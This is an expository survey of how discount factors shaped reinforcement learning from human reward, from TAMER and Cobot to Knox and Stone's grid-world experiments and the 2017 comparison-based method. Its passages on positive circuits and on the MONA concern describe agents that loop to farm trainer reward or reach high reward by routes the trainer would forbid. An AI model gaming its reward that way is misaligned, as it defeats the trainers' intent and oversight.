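# Discounting and Short-Sighted Learning in the Move from Trainer Reward to Comparison-Based Reward Learning

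## Discounting, value and short-sighted learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game or a simulated robot, is called its environment. Usually a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward, such as a point for each enemy ship shot down or a small penalty for every second spent in a maze. But nobody has a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer, so for goals like these researchers have let people supply the reward by watching the agent and judging what it does.

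Anyone who trains an agent from human feedback has to decide how much weight the agent should give to future feedback relative to current feedback. The discount factor sets this weight, and so determines how much of the planning the algorithm does and how much it leaves to the person. Through the 2000s and early 2010s, most researchers who trained agents with live human feedback gave later feedback little weight or none. Then Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted a model of reward to people's comparisons of short video clips and trained agents on that model with the much higher discount factor usual in deep reinforcement learning. Developers of language models later adopted this method.

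### Return and the discount factor

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state. Its policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

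The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 1$, a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now. At $\gamma = 0$, only the reward for the current action counts, and the learning is called myopic.

An episodic task, such as a game of Pong, has a final state after which no reward counts. A continuing task, such as keeping a chemical plant at the right temperature, has no natural end, so without a discount its return can grow without limit. With $\gamma$ below 1, the return stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the discount also gives standard planning methods strong guarantees of reaching an answer.

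Researchers often discount in episodic tasks too, where the sum would be finite anyway. One reason is to reduce noise. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) take the undiscounted total as the real goal, but use $\gamma$ to give distant rewards less weight. Those rewards depend on so many other actions that they carry little information about the current one, so discounting them makes learning steadier but adds some bias. A discount factor in a paper's appendix may therefore be just the setting that worked well in training, rather than a judgment about what later rewards are worth.

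The choice of discount factor $\gamma$ can change which behaviour is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a fork in the road. The right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. This return is zero at $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, and peaks at 12.5 when $\gamma = 0.5$. If the left-hand branch gives a modest reward, a moderately far-sighted agent turns right, while very short-sighted and very far-sighted agents turn left.

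### Steps and seconds

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which serves as a rough horizon, the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, give the standard example of $\gamma = 0.99$, which means a horizon of about 100 steps. The horizon is soft, so a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of the weight of an immediate reward at this setting.

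How far ahead an agent looks depends on how long its steps last as well as on $\gamma$. If the agent takes $n$ steps per second, a reward one second later is weighted by $\gamma^n$. Knox and Stone (2014) used this conversion in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, where they surveyed earlier work on human feedback. They observed that $\gamma$ is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward, and that most of the human-feedback projects used lower values than is typical. A 2011 experiment in which Pilarski and colleagues had people train a prosthesis controller seemed to be an exception, with $\gamma = 0.99$. But its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps away and kept only $0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$ of its weight. The system was therefore short-sighted on the timescale of a person watching it.

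The table compares that experiment with a grid-world task that Knox and Stone ran themselves, the Atari games of the 2017 paper, and a system that played the video game Dota 2. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a discount factor of $1 - 1/6300$ for the Dota 2 system.

| Setting | $\gamma$ | Steps per second | Rough horizon | Weight of a reward one second later |
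|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthesis controller, as described by Knox and Stone | 0.99 | 200 | 0.5 seconds | 0.13 |
| Atari games, Christiano and colleagues | 0.99 | 15 | 6.7 seconds | 0.86 |
| Grid world, Knox and Stone | 0.99 | 1.25 | 80 seconds | 0.99 |
| Dota 2, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* | 0.99984 | 7.6 | 14 minutes | 0.999 |

The first three rows share a discount factor, yet their horizons differ by a factor of 160.

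A discount factor can also be calculated from a chosen time horizon. Holme and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated detonation engine and wanted the same physical horizon $T_h$ however often the controller acted, so they set $\gamma = 1 - \Delta t / T_h$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between decisions. With a horizon of 10 time units and decisions 0.25 to 8 units apart, $\gamma$ ranges from 0.975 down to 0.2. The horizon is the same 10 units at both extremes, even though 0.2 is a very low discount factor. Shorter intervals make it harder to tell which actions led to a reward, because more actions precede it.

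### Value and advantage

An agent that cares about later rewards needs some way to judge an action before those rewards come in. Value functions do that job. The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy, and the value of an action is the return to expect after taking that action first:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s] \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$$

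Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes, $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state.

Subtracting the value of the state from the value of the action gives the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Schulman and colleagues interpret the advantage as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behavior. An asterisk marks a quantity under the best possible policy, as in $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$. The optimal advantage $A^*$ is never positive, because no action can beat the best one. It is 0 for a best action. For any other action, its size is the expected return lost by taking that action, following the definition in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022).

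A corridor of four cells illustrates all of this. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move forward or stay. Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

Cell 3 is worth 1 because the reward is one action away. Cell 2 is one step further back and worth 0.9, and cell 1 is worth 0.81. A far-sighted learner learns these values in the same backward order, starting with every cell at 0. It learns the value of cell 3 when it enters the goal, the value of cell 2 when it later steps from there into cell 3, and so on back to the start. Staying put delays the reward by one step, so that action is worth 0.9 times the value of the cell.

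| Cell | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ of forward | $Q^*$ of stay | $A^*$ of forward | $A^*$ of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.081 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |

(If the environment sent the agent straight back to cell 1 on reaching the goal, the corridor would be a continuing task. Reward would then arrive every third step, and cell 1 would be worth about 2.99.)

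A learner with $\gamma = 0$ that receives the raw reward in this corridor learns to go forward in cell 3, where going forward gives a reward of 1 and staying gives 0. In cells 1 and 2 both actions give 0, so it can't learn to prefer either one, however much experience it has. It may still reach the goal by choosing at random, because the corridor has no way to go backward, but it hasn't learned how to get there from those cells.

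The same learner reaches the goal if its rewards are the advantages. In every cell, moving forward scores 0 and staying scores less than 0, so comparing immediate rewards is enough. The learner still considers only the current action. Whoever produced the labels had to look ahead, because marking down staying in cell 1 by 0.081 required knowing the value of cell 1 and how much value a wasted step would lose.

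### Who looks ahead

Foresight can come from the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the policy, or from the person who supplies the label. The discount factor sets how far ahead the optimiser counts rewards, but it doesn't affect how far ahead the person thinks. Much of the confusion about "myopic" training comes from treating these as the same thing.

When neither looks ahead, the learner gets stuck in cells 1 and 2. Not looking ahead works well enough for single choices whose consequences all arrive at once, but it works poorly for tasks that need a series of steps.

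The corridor learner that was given advantages is a short-sighted optimiser with far-sighted labels. TAMER, a 2009 framework for training agents by live human reward, has the same form, with $\gamma = 0$. So does the method in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), described there as "short-sighted optimization with far-sighted reward". With $\gamma = 0$ the reward for an action is already its value, so, as Knox and Stone point out, the learner only has to predict what label the person would give. This is technically convenient, but the person has to micromanage. The labels also teach a way of behaving without conveying the goal, so they are no help if the corridor is blocked and a side door is opened.

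Ordinary reinforcement learning pairs a far-sighted optimiser with short-sighted labels. The person only has to recognise success when it happens, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. In Knox and Stone's example, the trainer gives 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. An agent that learns from such simple labels can find routes its trainer did not know and can replan when the usual one is blocked. It can also find routes to high reward that the trainer would have forbidden, which is what worries Farquhar and colleagues.

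Even if both look ahead, the future does not count twice when the optimal advantages are exact. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that when the highest available reward in every state is 0, taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. The best return from any state is then 0, so neither the future nor $\gamma$ affects the comparison between actions. A learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ and one with $\gamma = 0$ would walk the corridor in the same way.

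That result depends heavily on the best action earning exactly zero, and someone pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad" has no particular reason to reward it that way. Suppose the person labels each action with its value $Q^*$ instead of its advantage, which is natural if they praise whatever looks promising. In cell 3, forward then earns 1 and staying earns 0.9. The short-sighted learner still goes forward. The far-sighted one compares 1 for finishing with $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$ for staying forever, so it never enters the goal. Knox and colleagues find the same weakness when an algorithm learns advantages imperfectly from data. The harm depends on how much reward the agent can collect by going round a loop.

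Historians can usually find the optimiser's horizon on record, as a discount factor and a step length. They have to infer the labeller's horizon from the instructions labellers received and from how labellers behaved. A single trainer may well mix the two kinds of judgement, praising one step for what it leads to and the next because it looks nice.

Before 2017, work with live human reward mostly used short-sighted optimisers, so trainers had to account for long-term consequences in the rewards they gave. TAMER was the extreme case. Christiano and colleagues combined a far-sighted optimiser ($\gamma$ of 0.99 or 0.995) with short-sighted labels. They told raters to judge only what they saw happen in clips one to two seconds long.

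## Agents trained by live human reward, 2001 to 2011

Usually, a person watches an agent on a screen, or a robot in the room, and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. The computer stores each press as a time-stamped number, typically +1 or −1, and the agent's behaviour changes while the person is still watching. Knox and Stone call this interactive shaping, after the way animal trainers reward closer and closer approximations of a trick. The trainer doesn't need to know how to program or how to do the task. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) remark that "everyone's a critic" and contrast shaping with teaching by demonstration, where someone has to control the agent.

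A key press carries little information, though. It comes late, because people take time to react, and it doesn't show which recent action the person had in mind, or whether they liked the action itself or what it would lead to. Designers had to make assumptions about all of this, and their discount factors depended on those assumptions.

### Cobot and the kitchen agent

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program that users could train in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people talk and act by typing commands. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, bringing up sports, introducing two users to each other or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which people sign up to a statement. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Commands they already used on one another, such as "hug" and "spank", counted as weaker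 signals. The designers credited each signal to Cobot's latest action and then passed it back to earlier actions using standard reinforcement learning methods, much as they would have treated points in a game.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. One user gave 594 of these, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose roll calls 99% of the time. The average reward fell over the five months. Users got bored, and those who were satisfied stopped giving feedback. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success in this setting. This is a problem for any algorithm that tries to maximise the sum of future human reward, since trainers may stop giving rewards once the agent does what they want.

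Thomaz and Breazeal's agent, from the second half of the 2000s, learned a cooking task in a virtual kitchen using Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each step, the algorithm revises one entry using the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The reward at each step was the trainer's signal plus a reward from the environment. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, objected to adding the two signals, arguing that they contain different information and need different treatment. Their own system, TAMER, learned only from the trainer's signal.

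### How TAMER works

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It builds a model, written $\hat H(s,a)$, that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. At every time step the program runs through the same loop:

1. Read the trainer's feedback since the last step as a single number, $h$. If $h$ is zero, go straight to step 4, because the trainer may have looked away or may have finished training.
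2. Divide the credit for $h$ among the agent's recent actions.
3. Compare $h$ with what the model predicted for those actions, and adjust the model to reduce the error.
4. Look up the current state, predict the trainer's reward for each available action, and take the action with the highest prediction.

Step 2 is needed when the agent acts faster than a person can respond. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks with very different speeds. In Tetris, an action is the final placement of a piece, and trainers had more than a second for each one, so the whole signal could go to the latest action. In mountain car, where a simulated car must swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill, the agent took a new action about every 150 milliseconds.

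To divide the credit, the designers chose a probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. The credits add up to 1. For mountain car, the designers assumed that the delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as a step ends. The latest action is less than 0.15 seconds old, too recent for anyone to have reacted to it, so it gets no credit. The one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

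Step 3 is supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples. Let $\phi_i$ be a list of numbers that describes recent action $i$ and the state the agent took it in. The model predicts reward by multiplying these numbers by weights $w$ and adding up the results. After each signal, the program averages the recent descriptions according to their credit and corrects the weights:

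$$\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i \phi_i \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The label is the feedback the trainer has just given, with no estimate of later feedback added.

Spreading credit backwards only corrects for the trainer's reaction time and does not make the agent far-sighted. In mountain car, a trainer's key press could affect the credit of actions up to 0.6 seconds old, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a reward at the end of a game can change the value of the opening move.

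TAMER uses a learned reward model to choose the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, which amounts to reinforcement learning with $\gamma = 0$. Its reward model came eight years before the one Christiano and colleagues fitted to comparisons of clips in 2017. They ran a far-sighted algorithm on their model. Knox and Stone had considered doing the same with TAMER's but dismissed it as "unnecessary extra computation", because the model already determined what the agent should do.

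The model only has to rank the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer's numbers do, and it doesn't need to match their exact values. The agent also didn't need random exploration in these tasks. When a trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted reward eventually drops below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead. This depends on the trainer knowing which actions are worth trying.

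Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained mountain-car agents, and at least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. The Tetris agents cleared an average of about 66 lines in their third game. When Knox and Stone applied a standard far-sighted algorithm to the game's own reward, it reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other researchers' methods, which searched directly for good policies, cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In mountain car, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five episodes and about as well after that.

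TAMER's advantage was speed. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they didn't think they could get the agent to play better. An agent that maximises the trainer's immediate approval cannot improve on the trainer's judgement of individual moves.

### Foresight in the trainer's feedback

Knox, Fasel and Stone had set out the reasoning behind $\gamma = 0$ in their position paper of March 2009. In a typical checkers program, the reward is zero until the game ends, so the algorithm has to work out which moves won or lost it. A human trainer can mark down a bad move immediately, even if it loses no pieces, because the trainer can see where it leads. Knox and colleagues therefore supposed that feedback reflects the trainer's beliefs about an action's long-term effects, which makes it closer to the action's long-term value than to its immediate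 goodness. If they are right, the trainer has largely solved the hardest part of reinforcement learning, linking actions to later outcomes, before the algorithm starts. Adding up future feedback would then count many of the same consequences twice.

They called this a conjecture and had not tested it. They used "value" in its everyday sense and did not claim that trainers estimate it numerically. Their account does not specify whether the feedback resembles the value of an action or its advantage, a distinction that became important in work on human preferences from 2022. The difference hardly matters for TAMER, because both quantities rank the actions in a given state in the same order, but it can determine whether a far-sighted learner ever reaches the goal, as in the corridor example.

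The 2009 Tetris experiment is weak evidence for the conjecture, because a trainer could give useful feedback without thinking ahead. The model described each placement by how it changed the board, and a placement that leaves a gap looks bad immediately. The mountain car experiment is better evidence. The car has to move away from the goal to build up speed, so a trainer who rewarded only movement towards the goal would leave it stuck in the valley. The successful trainers presumably rewarded some of the backward swings with the later climb in mind.

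But Knox and Stone had told the trainers what score to aim for, and the reported results leave out each person's first run, which counted as practice. People can evidently consider later consequences when giving feedback if the goal is clear and the task is simple. The results don't show whether they do so without prompting, or on a task they don't understand well. Knox and Stone also wrote that TAMER might need changes when the trainer can't see the behaviour for a while or when its results take time to appear.

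Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, compared TAMER's choices to the "relatively hedonistic" way that pets and young children decide between options. An agent that chooses this way needs a trainer who micromanages it. In mountain car, a single reward for reaching the top would teach the agent only about the last push, so the trainer also has to teach the earlier swings, for each combination of position and speed that calls for a different action. Knox, Stone and Breazeal wrote that far-sighted algorithms would take much of this work off the trainer but were harder to design. In 2013 they still judged TAMER better at many complex tasks than the best far-sighted methods for learning from human reward.

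### The discount factors of the other projects

Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) compared the earlier projects and was the first to point out the wider pattern of low discount factors. The comparison covered Cobot, the kitchen agent, the prosthesis controller and three robot-training projects, by Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), León and colleagues (2011), and Suay and Chernova (2011). The horizons in the table are calculated as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

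| Project | What people trained | Type of task | $\gamma$ | Rough horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Tetris and mountain-car agents | Episodic | 0 | 1 |
| Cobot | Chat agent | Continuing | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Thomaz and Breazeal | Simulated cook | Episodic | 0.75 | 4 |
| Suay and Chernova | Robot | Continuing | 0.75 | 4 |
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues | Robot, by voice | Episodic | 0.9 | 10 |
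| León and colleagues | Robot | Continuing | 0.9 | 10 |
| Pilarski and colleagues | Prosthesis controller | Continuing | 0.99 | 100 |

The prosthesis controller counts as short-sighted only because its steps last 5 milliseconds, which leaves a reward one second away with about 0.134 of its weight. The weight halves every 69 steps, or about a third of a second, which is within the range of reaction times that TAMER's designers assumed. If a trainer responds 0.4 seconds after a movement, the reward counts for only about 45% of its full weight when the algorithm values that movement. The trainer's delay therefore took up much of the short period over which the controller gave rewards substantial weight.

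Cobot took 63,123 actions over five months, or roughly one every three and a half minutes, so its horizon of 3.3 actions lasted almost 12 minutes, far longer than the 6.7 seconds of the Atari agents in the 2017 paper. Cobot was short-sighted when measured in steps, whereas the prosthesis controller was short-sighted when measured in seconds. A better unit for comparing them may be the shortest stretch of behaviour that a trainer can judge separately, which is one chat-room remark for Cobot and perhaps half a second of movement for the prosthesis. Measured this way, both horizons covered only a few judgements.

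The rest of the pattern is also uneven. Two of the robot projects used a discount factor of 0.9, the usual lower limit for programmed rewards. Thomaz and Breazeal, like Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues, combined human reward with reward from the environment, so their discount factors applied to both and can't be taken as a view about human feedback alone.

Little evidence shows why most of these researchers chose their discount factors. Knox and Stone report no reasons from the other teams, and they had to write to the researchers to get the values for Cobot and for the Tenorio-Gonzalez and León projects. The 2001 paper on Cobot gives no discount factor and refers readers elsewhere for details of the algorithm. These omissions suggest that at least some of the teams treated $\gamma$ as a routine setting.

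In defending their choice of short-sighted learning in 2009, TAMER's designers argued only that far-sighted learning from a trainer's feedback was unnecessary. In 2012, they made the stronger claim that far-sighted learning could stop an agent from doing its task at all, and they connected this problem to people's habit of giving more reward than punishment.

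## Experiments on how far ahead an agent should weigh human reward, 2012 to 2017

Knox and Stone began their 2012 argument by adding up the rewards and punishments that each trainer gave, using the logs of two TAMER experiments in which 27 people had trained Tetris agents and 19 had trained mountain-car agents. Over the session, 45 of the 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts of both. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

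Thomaz and Breazeal had seen the same habit in their virtual kitchen. Sixteen of their 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when the simulated cook usually performed worst. Knox and Stone call this reward positivity. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) discusses ways to make a TAMER-style algorithm less sensitive to it.

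### Positive circuits

Mostly positive reward does little harm to an agent with $\gamma = 0$, which only compares the actions available now. A far-sighted agent adds up rewards over time, so its behavior depends on whether the total keeps growing.

Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a door and nothing for a step away from it. By stepping forward and back over and over, the robot collects an average of 0.5 per step. This is a positive circuit, a loop of behaviour that earns a net positive reward each time round. If the episode ends at the door, the rewards end there too. At $\gamma = 0.99$, staying in the loop is worth about

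$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.5 = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

By comparison, a 19-step walk to the door with a reward of 1 for every step is worth about 17.4. Even when the robot is one step from the door, turning back is worth more unless going through earns about 50, which would take about 50 presses of the reward key. At $\gamma = 0.9$ about five presses would be enough, and at $\gamma = 0.7$ two would. At $\gamma = 1$ the loop has unlimited value, so no finite reward at the door can match it.

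People who write reward functions had known about such loops since the late 1990s. Knox and Stone connected them to human trainers, and doubted that people could avoid creating them. A proof in *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents that work from images, shows how strict the requirement is. Measure progress on a task as a number from 0 to 1, and let $F(\varphi,\psi)$ be the reward for going from progress $\varphi$ to progress $\psi$. The rewards round every closed loop add up to zero if and only if

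$$F(\varphi,\psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$$

for some function $h$. If the rewards have this form, everything cancels when the agent returns to its starting point, just as a walker who comes home has climbed and descended the same height. To prove the converse, let $h(x)$ be the reward for going from 0 to $x$. Going from 0 to $x$ and back must pay nothing, so the return trip pays $-h(x)$. The round trip from 0 to $\varphi$ to $\psi$ and back to 0 then pays $h(\varphi) + F(\varphi,\psi) - h(\psi)$, and setting this to zero gives the formula.

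A trainer who followed this rule would take away for each step back exactly the reward given for the step forward. Rewarding the agent for being in a good place breaks the rule, because the agent can stay there and collect the reward again. In a task with a goal, the trainer can be less exact, since the agent has no reason to repeat a loop that loses reward. But no loop may produce a net gain, and the trainer has to ensure this while pressing two keys in real time. Knox and Stone therefore predicted in 2012 that $\gamma = 0$ would generally work best in tasks that end at a goal.

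### Mountain car with fixed reward models

For their first test, Knox and Stone took the reward models that 19 people had produced by training TAMER agents on mountain car. They kept the models fixed and ran a far-sighted learning algorithm on each at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each run lasted 4,000 episodes, and an episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. The worst possible result was to run out of time in all of the last 500 episodes.

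All 19 models gave this worst possible result at $\gamma = 1$, and 18 did at $\gamma = 0.99$. The algorithm was still doing what it was built to do, since for every model the car collected more predicted human reward per episode at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. The cars at $\gamma = 1$ also performed well early in training and then collapsed, which makes sense if the algorithm needed time to discover a circuit. Knox and Stone watched five of these cars, and each kept going round roughly the same states until time ran out.

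One important weakness of the experiment is that the 19 people had been training short-sighted agents and might have given different feedback to an agent that responded differently. Holding the reward models fixed shows the effect of $\gamma$ clearly, but it prevents trainers from adapting their feedback.

### VI-TAMER and the grid world

To let trainers adapt, Knox and Stone needed an agent that could plan far ahead on a reward model that was still changing. They later named their algorithm VI-TAMER. It combines TAMER's reward model $\hat H$ with value iteration, a standard planning method, and runs three processes side by side:

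1. TAMER updates $\hat H(s,a)$ from the trainer's key presses.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, value iteration goes through all the states and revises the value of each one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\left[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

3. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest $\hat H(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$.

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, so the agent needs a map of its environment. With the map, it can compute the value of a distant cell without going there. When $\gamma = 0$, the second process has no effect and the agent is a TAMER agent. The 2017 method has the same two parts, but its algorithms work without a map.

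In the grid world each step lasted about 0.8 seconds, which was enough time for about 40 sweeps of value iteration. Within a few steps of any change in the reward model, the agent was acting almost optimally for the new model. Knox and Stone wanted this so that if the agent behaved badly, the reason was probably that maximising human reward at that discount factor was the wrong objective, and not that the agent was maximising it poorly.

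Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each person to one of five discount factors. The trainers had to teach "Kermitbot", a robot frog, to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They could reward and punish however they liked, and the half whose robots did best earned 25% more. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

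After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, between 7 and 10 for each discount factor. The robots did worse as $\gamma$ rose. The share that reached the water all five times differed significantly between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ ($p = 0.0006$) and between 0 and 0.9 ($p = 0.03$), but not between 0 and 0.7, though with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The trainers' feedback suggests that reward positivity was the cause. At each discount factor, Knox and Stone could find a threshold ratio of reward to punishment above which the robots never reached the water and below which they did. The threshold fell as $\gamma$ rose, so trainers had to be harsher with more far-sighted robots. Some trainers did adjust. Everyone at $\gamma = 0$ gave mostly reward, while most trainers at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly punishment. One trainer at 0.9 reported that the robot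 responded little to the reward key and that only the punishment key "worked".

The grid had only 30 cells, so Knox and Stone could search each learned reward model for positive circuits, which are loops whose total reward is positive. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83%. (Their articles also give figures of 86.6% and 66.7%. The first doesn't match the count, and the second is the share of trainers who gave mostly reward.) Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit.

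Making every reward signal negative would remove positive circuits, but the robot would then lose reward at each step and try to end the task as quickly as possible. Knox and Stone rejected this approach because the quickest ending might be a failure, such as a crash, and they wanted the trainer to decide which endings were good.

### Making the goal lead back to the start

Another way to deal with positive circuits is to change what happens at the goal. In an episodic task, an agent that receives mostly positive reward has a reason to avoid the goal, because the rewards stop there. Knox and Stone removed this reason in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) by making the task appear endless to the agent. They sent it back to the start each time it reached the goal and counted the rewards that came afterwards.

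Suppose a trainer adds the same bonus $c$ to every reward. In a continuing task, this raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy doesn't change. In an episodic task, the agent receives the bonus only until it finishes, so it collects more of it by taking longer.

In the four-cell corridor, entering the last cell earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose we add 0.5 to every reward. If the task ends at the goal, an agent in cell 3 earns 1.5 by finishing or a discounted total of 5 by staying where it is forever, so it stays. If the goal leads back to cell 1, going forward is worth about 8.7 and staying is still worth 5, so the agent keeps moving.

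Real trainers give more reward in some places than in others, and a loop that gave more reward than the route through the goal would still trap a far-sighted agent. But the trainer's job is much easier, because the right route only has to give more reward than the alternatives. The trainer no longer has to keep every loop from giving a net positive reward.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Performance was about the same at every discount factor below 1. The rate of complete success was highest at $\gamma = 0.99$, but not significantly higher than at 0, 0.7 or 0.9. Agents whose trainers gave relatively more reward now tended to do better, as one would normally expect. Knox and Stone described the result as the first known case of successful far-sighted learning from live human reward. The prosthesis controller had also used a $\gamma$ of 0.99,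 but that covered only half a second.

Since short-sighted agents had done about as well, Knox and Stone looked for some advantage to planning ahead. They started the agents that had learned to reach the water reliably in each of ten cells off the shortest route, which some of them might never have visited. Of the 19 successful agents at $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 reached the water from all ten cells within 100 steps. Agents with lower discount factors did worse. However, agents with different discount factors may have visited different parts of the maze during training, so the cells may not have been equally unfamiliar to them.

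In a harder test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ still reached the water, compared with 1 of 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 of 12 at $\gamma = 1$. No agent with $\gamma$ below 0.9 succeeded.

So some far-sighted agents had learned where the goal was as well as how to walk to it. But 10 of the 19 failed the harder test, and the trainers' methods may explain why. Many people seem to reward any move they would have made themselves, which teaches the agent a route but little about the goal. A high discount factor lets trainers communicate a goal but does not ensure that they do.

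### Larger problems and local bias

VI-TAMER could revisit all 30 cells about 40 times per step. No agent can do this in a world with billions of states. Most practical algorithms concentrate computation near the states the agent visits, which Knox and Stone call a local bias. Q-learning and the tree search used in Go programs both have this bias.

A new agent, aVI-TAMER, replaced VI-TAMER's full sweeps with a search through possible 40-step paths from its current position. The experiment kept $\gamma = 0.99$ and the continuing version of the maze. aVI-TAMER did much worse than VI-TAMER. It took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, against 70 for VI-TAMER, and far fewer aVI-TAMER agents reached it ten times ($p = 0.0001$).

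Knox and Stone again suspected reward positivity. Every cell starts with a value of 0. When the trainer gives mostly reward, the cells near the agent soon acquire positive values, while cells the search rarely or never reaches stay at 0. The agent therefore stays in the familiar area, where values are higher. Its search concentrates on the same cells, and their values rise further. The trainer can't easily break the cycle, because the agent has to go near the water before the trainer can reward it for doing so.

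A common way to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning is to start with high estimates for unfamiliar states. This works badly with a live trainer, because the agent would spend a long time trying things the trainer had just discouraged and would seem to be ignoring the feedback. Knox and Stone ruled the idea out for complex tasks in 2013, but by 2015 they thought a milder version might work, such as starting from an estimate of the average reward.

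Treating the task as continuing did not clearly help aVI-TAMER overall in the maze. It did help when Knox and Stone returned to the 19 mountain-car models with an algorithm that also had a local bias. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the cars reached the top about 153 steps sooner on average in the continuing version, but performance was still best at $\gamma = 0.7$ and very poor above 0.9.

A last experiment added a black pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. VI-TAMER did best when both the pit and the water sent the agent back to the start. When they ended the episode instead, the weaker optimiser, aVI-TAMER, did better than VI-TAMER, probably because it was less likely to find the positive circuits. Knox and Stone remark that an agent can do better by failing to achieve an undesirable objective than by achieving it.

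### What Knox and Stone recommended

The 2015 article advised that wherever a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing, even if the task naturally has an end. It recommended myopic learning for applications at the time, because nobody had solved the problems of local bias. It recommended far-sighted learning for research and expected the greatest future gains to come from it, probably in continuing tasks. It also warned that a different interface, different instructions or a different task might change the results.

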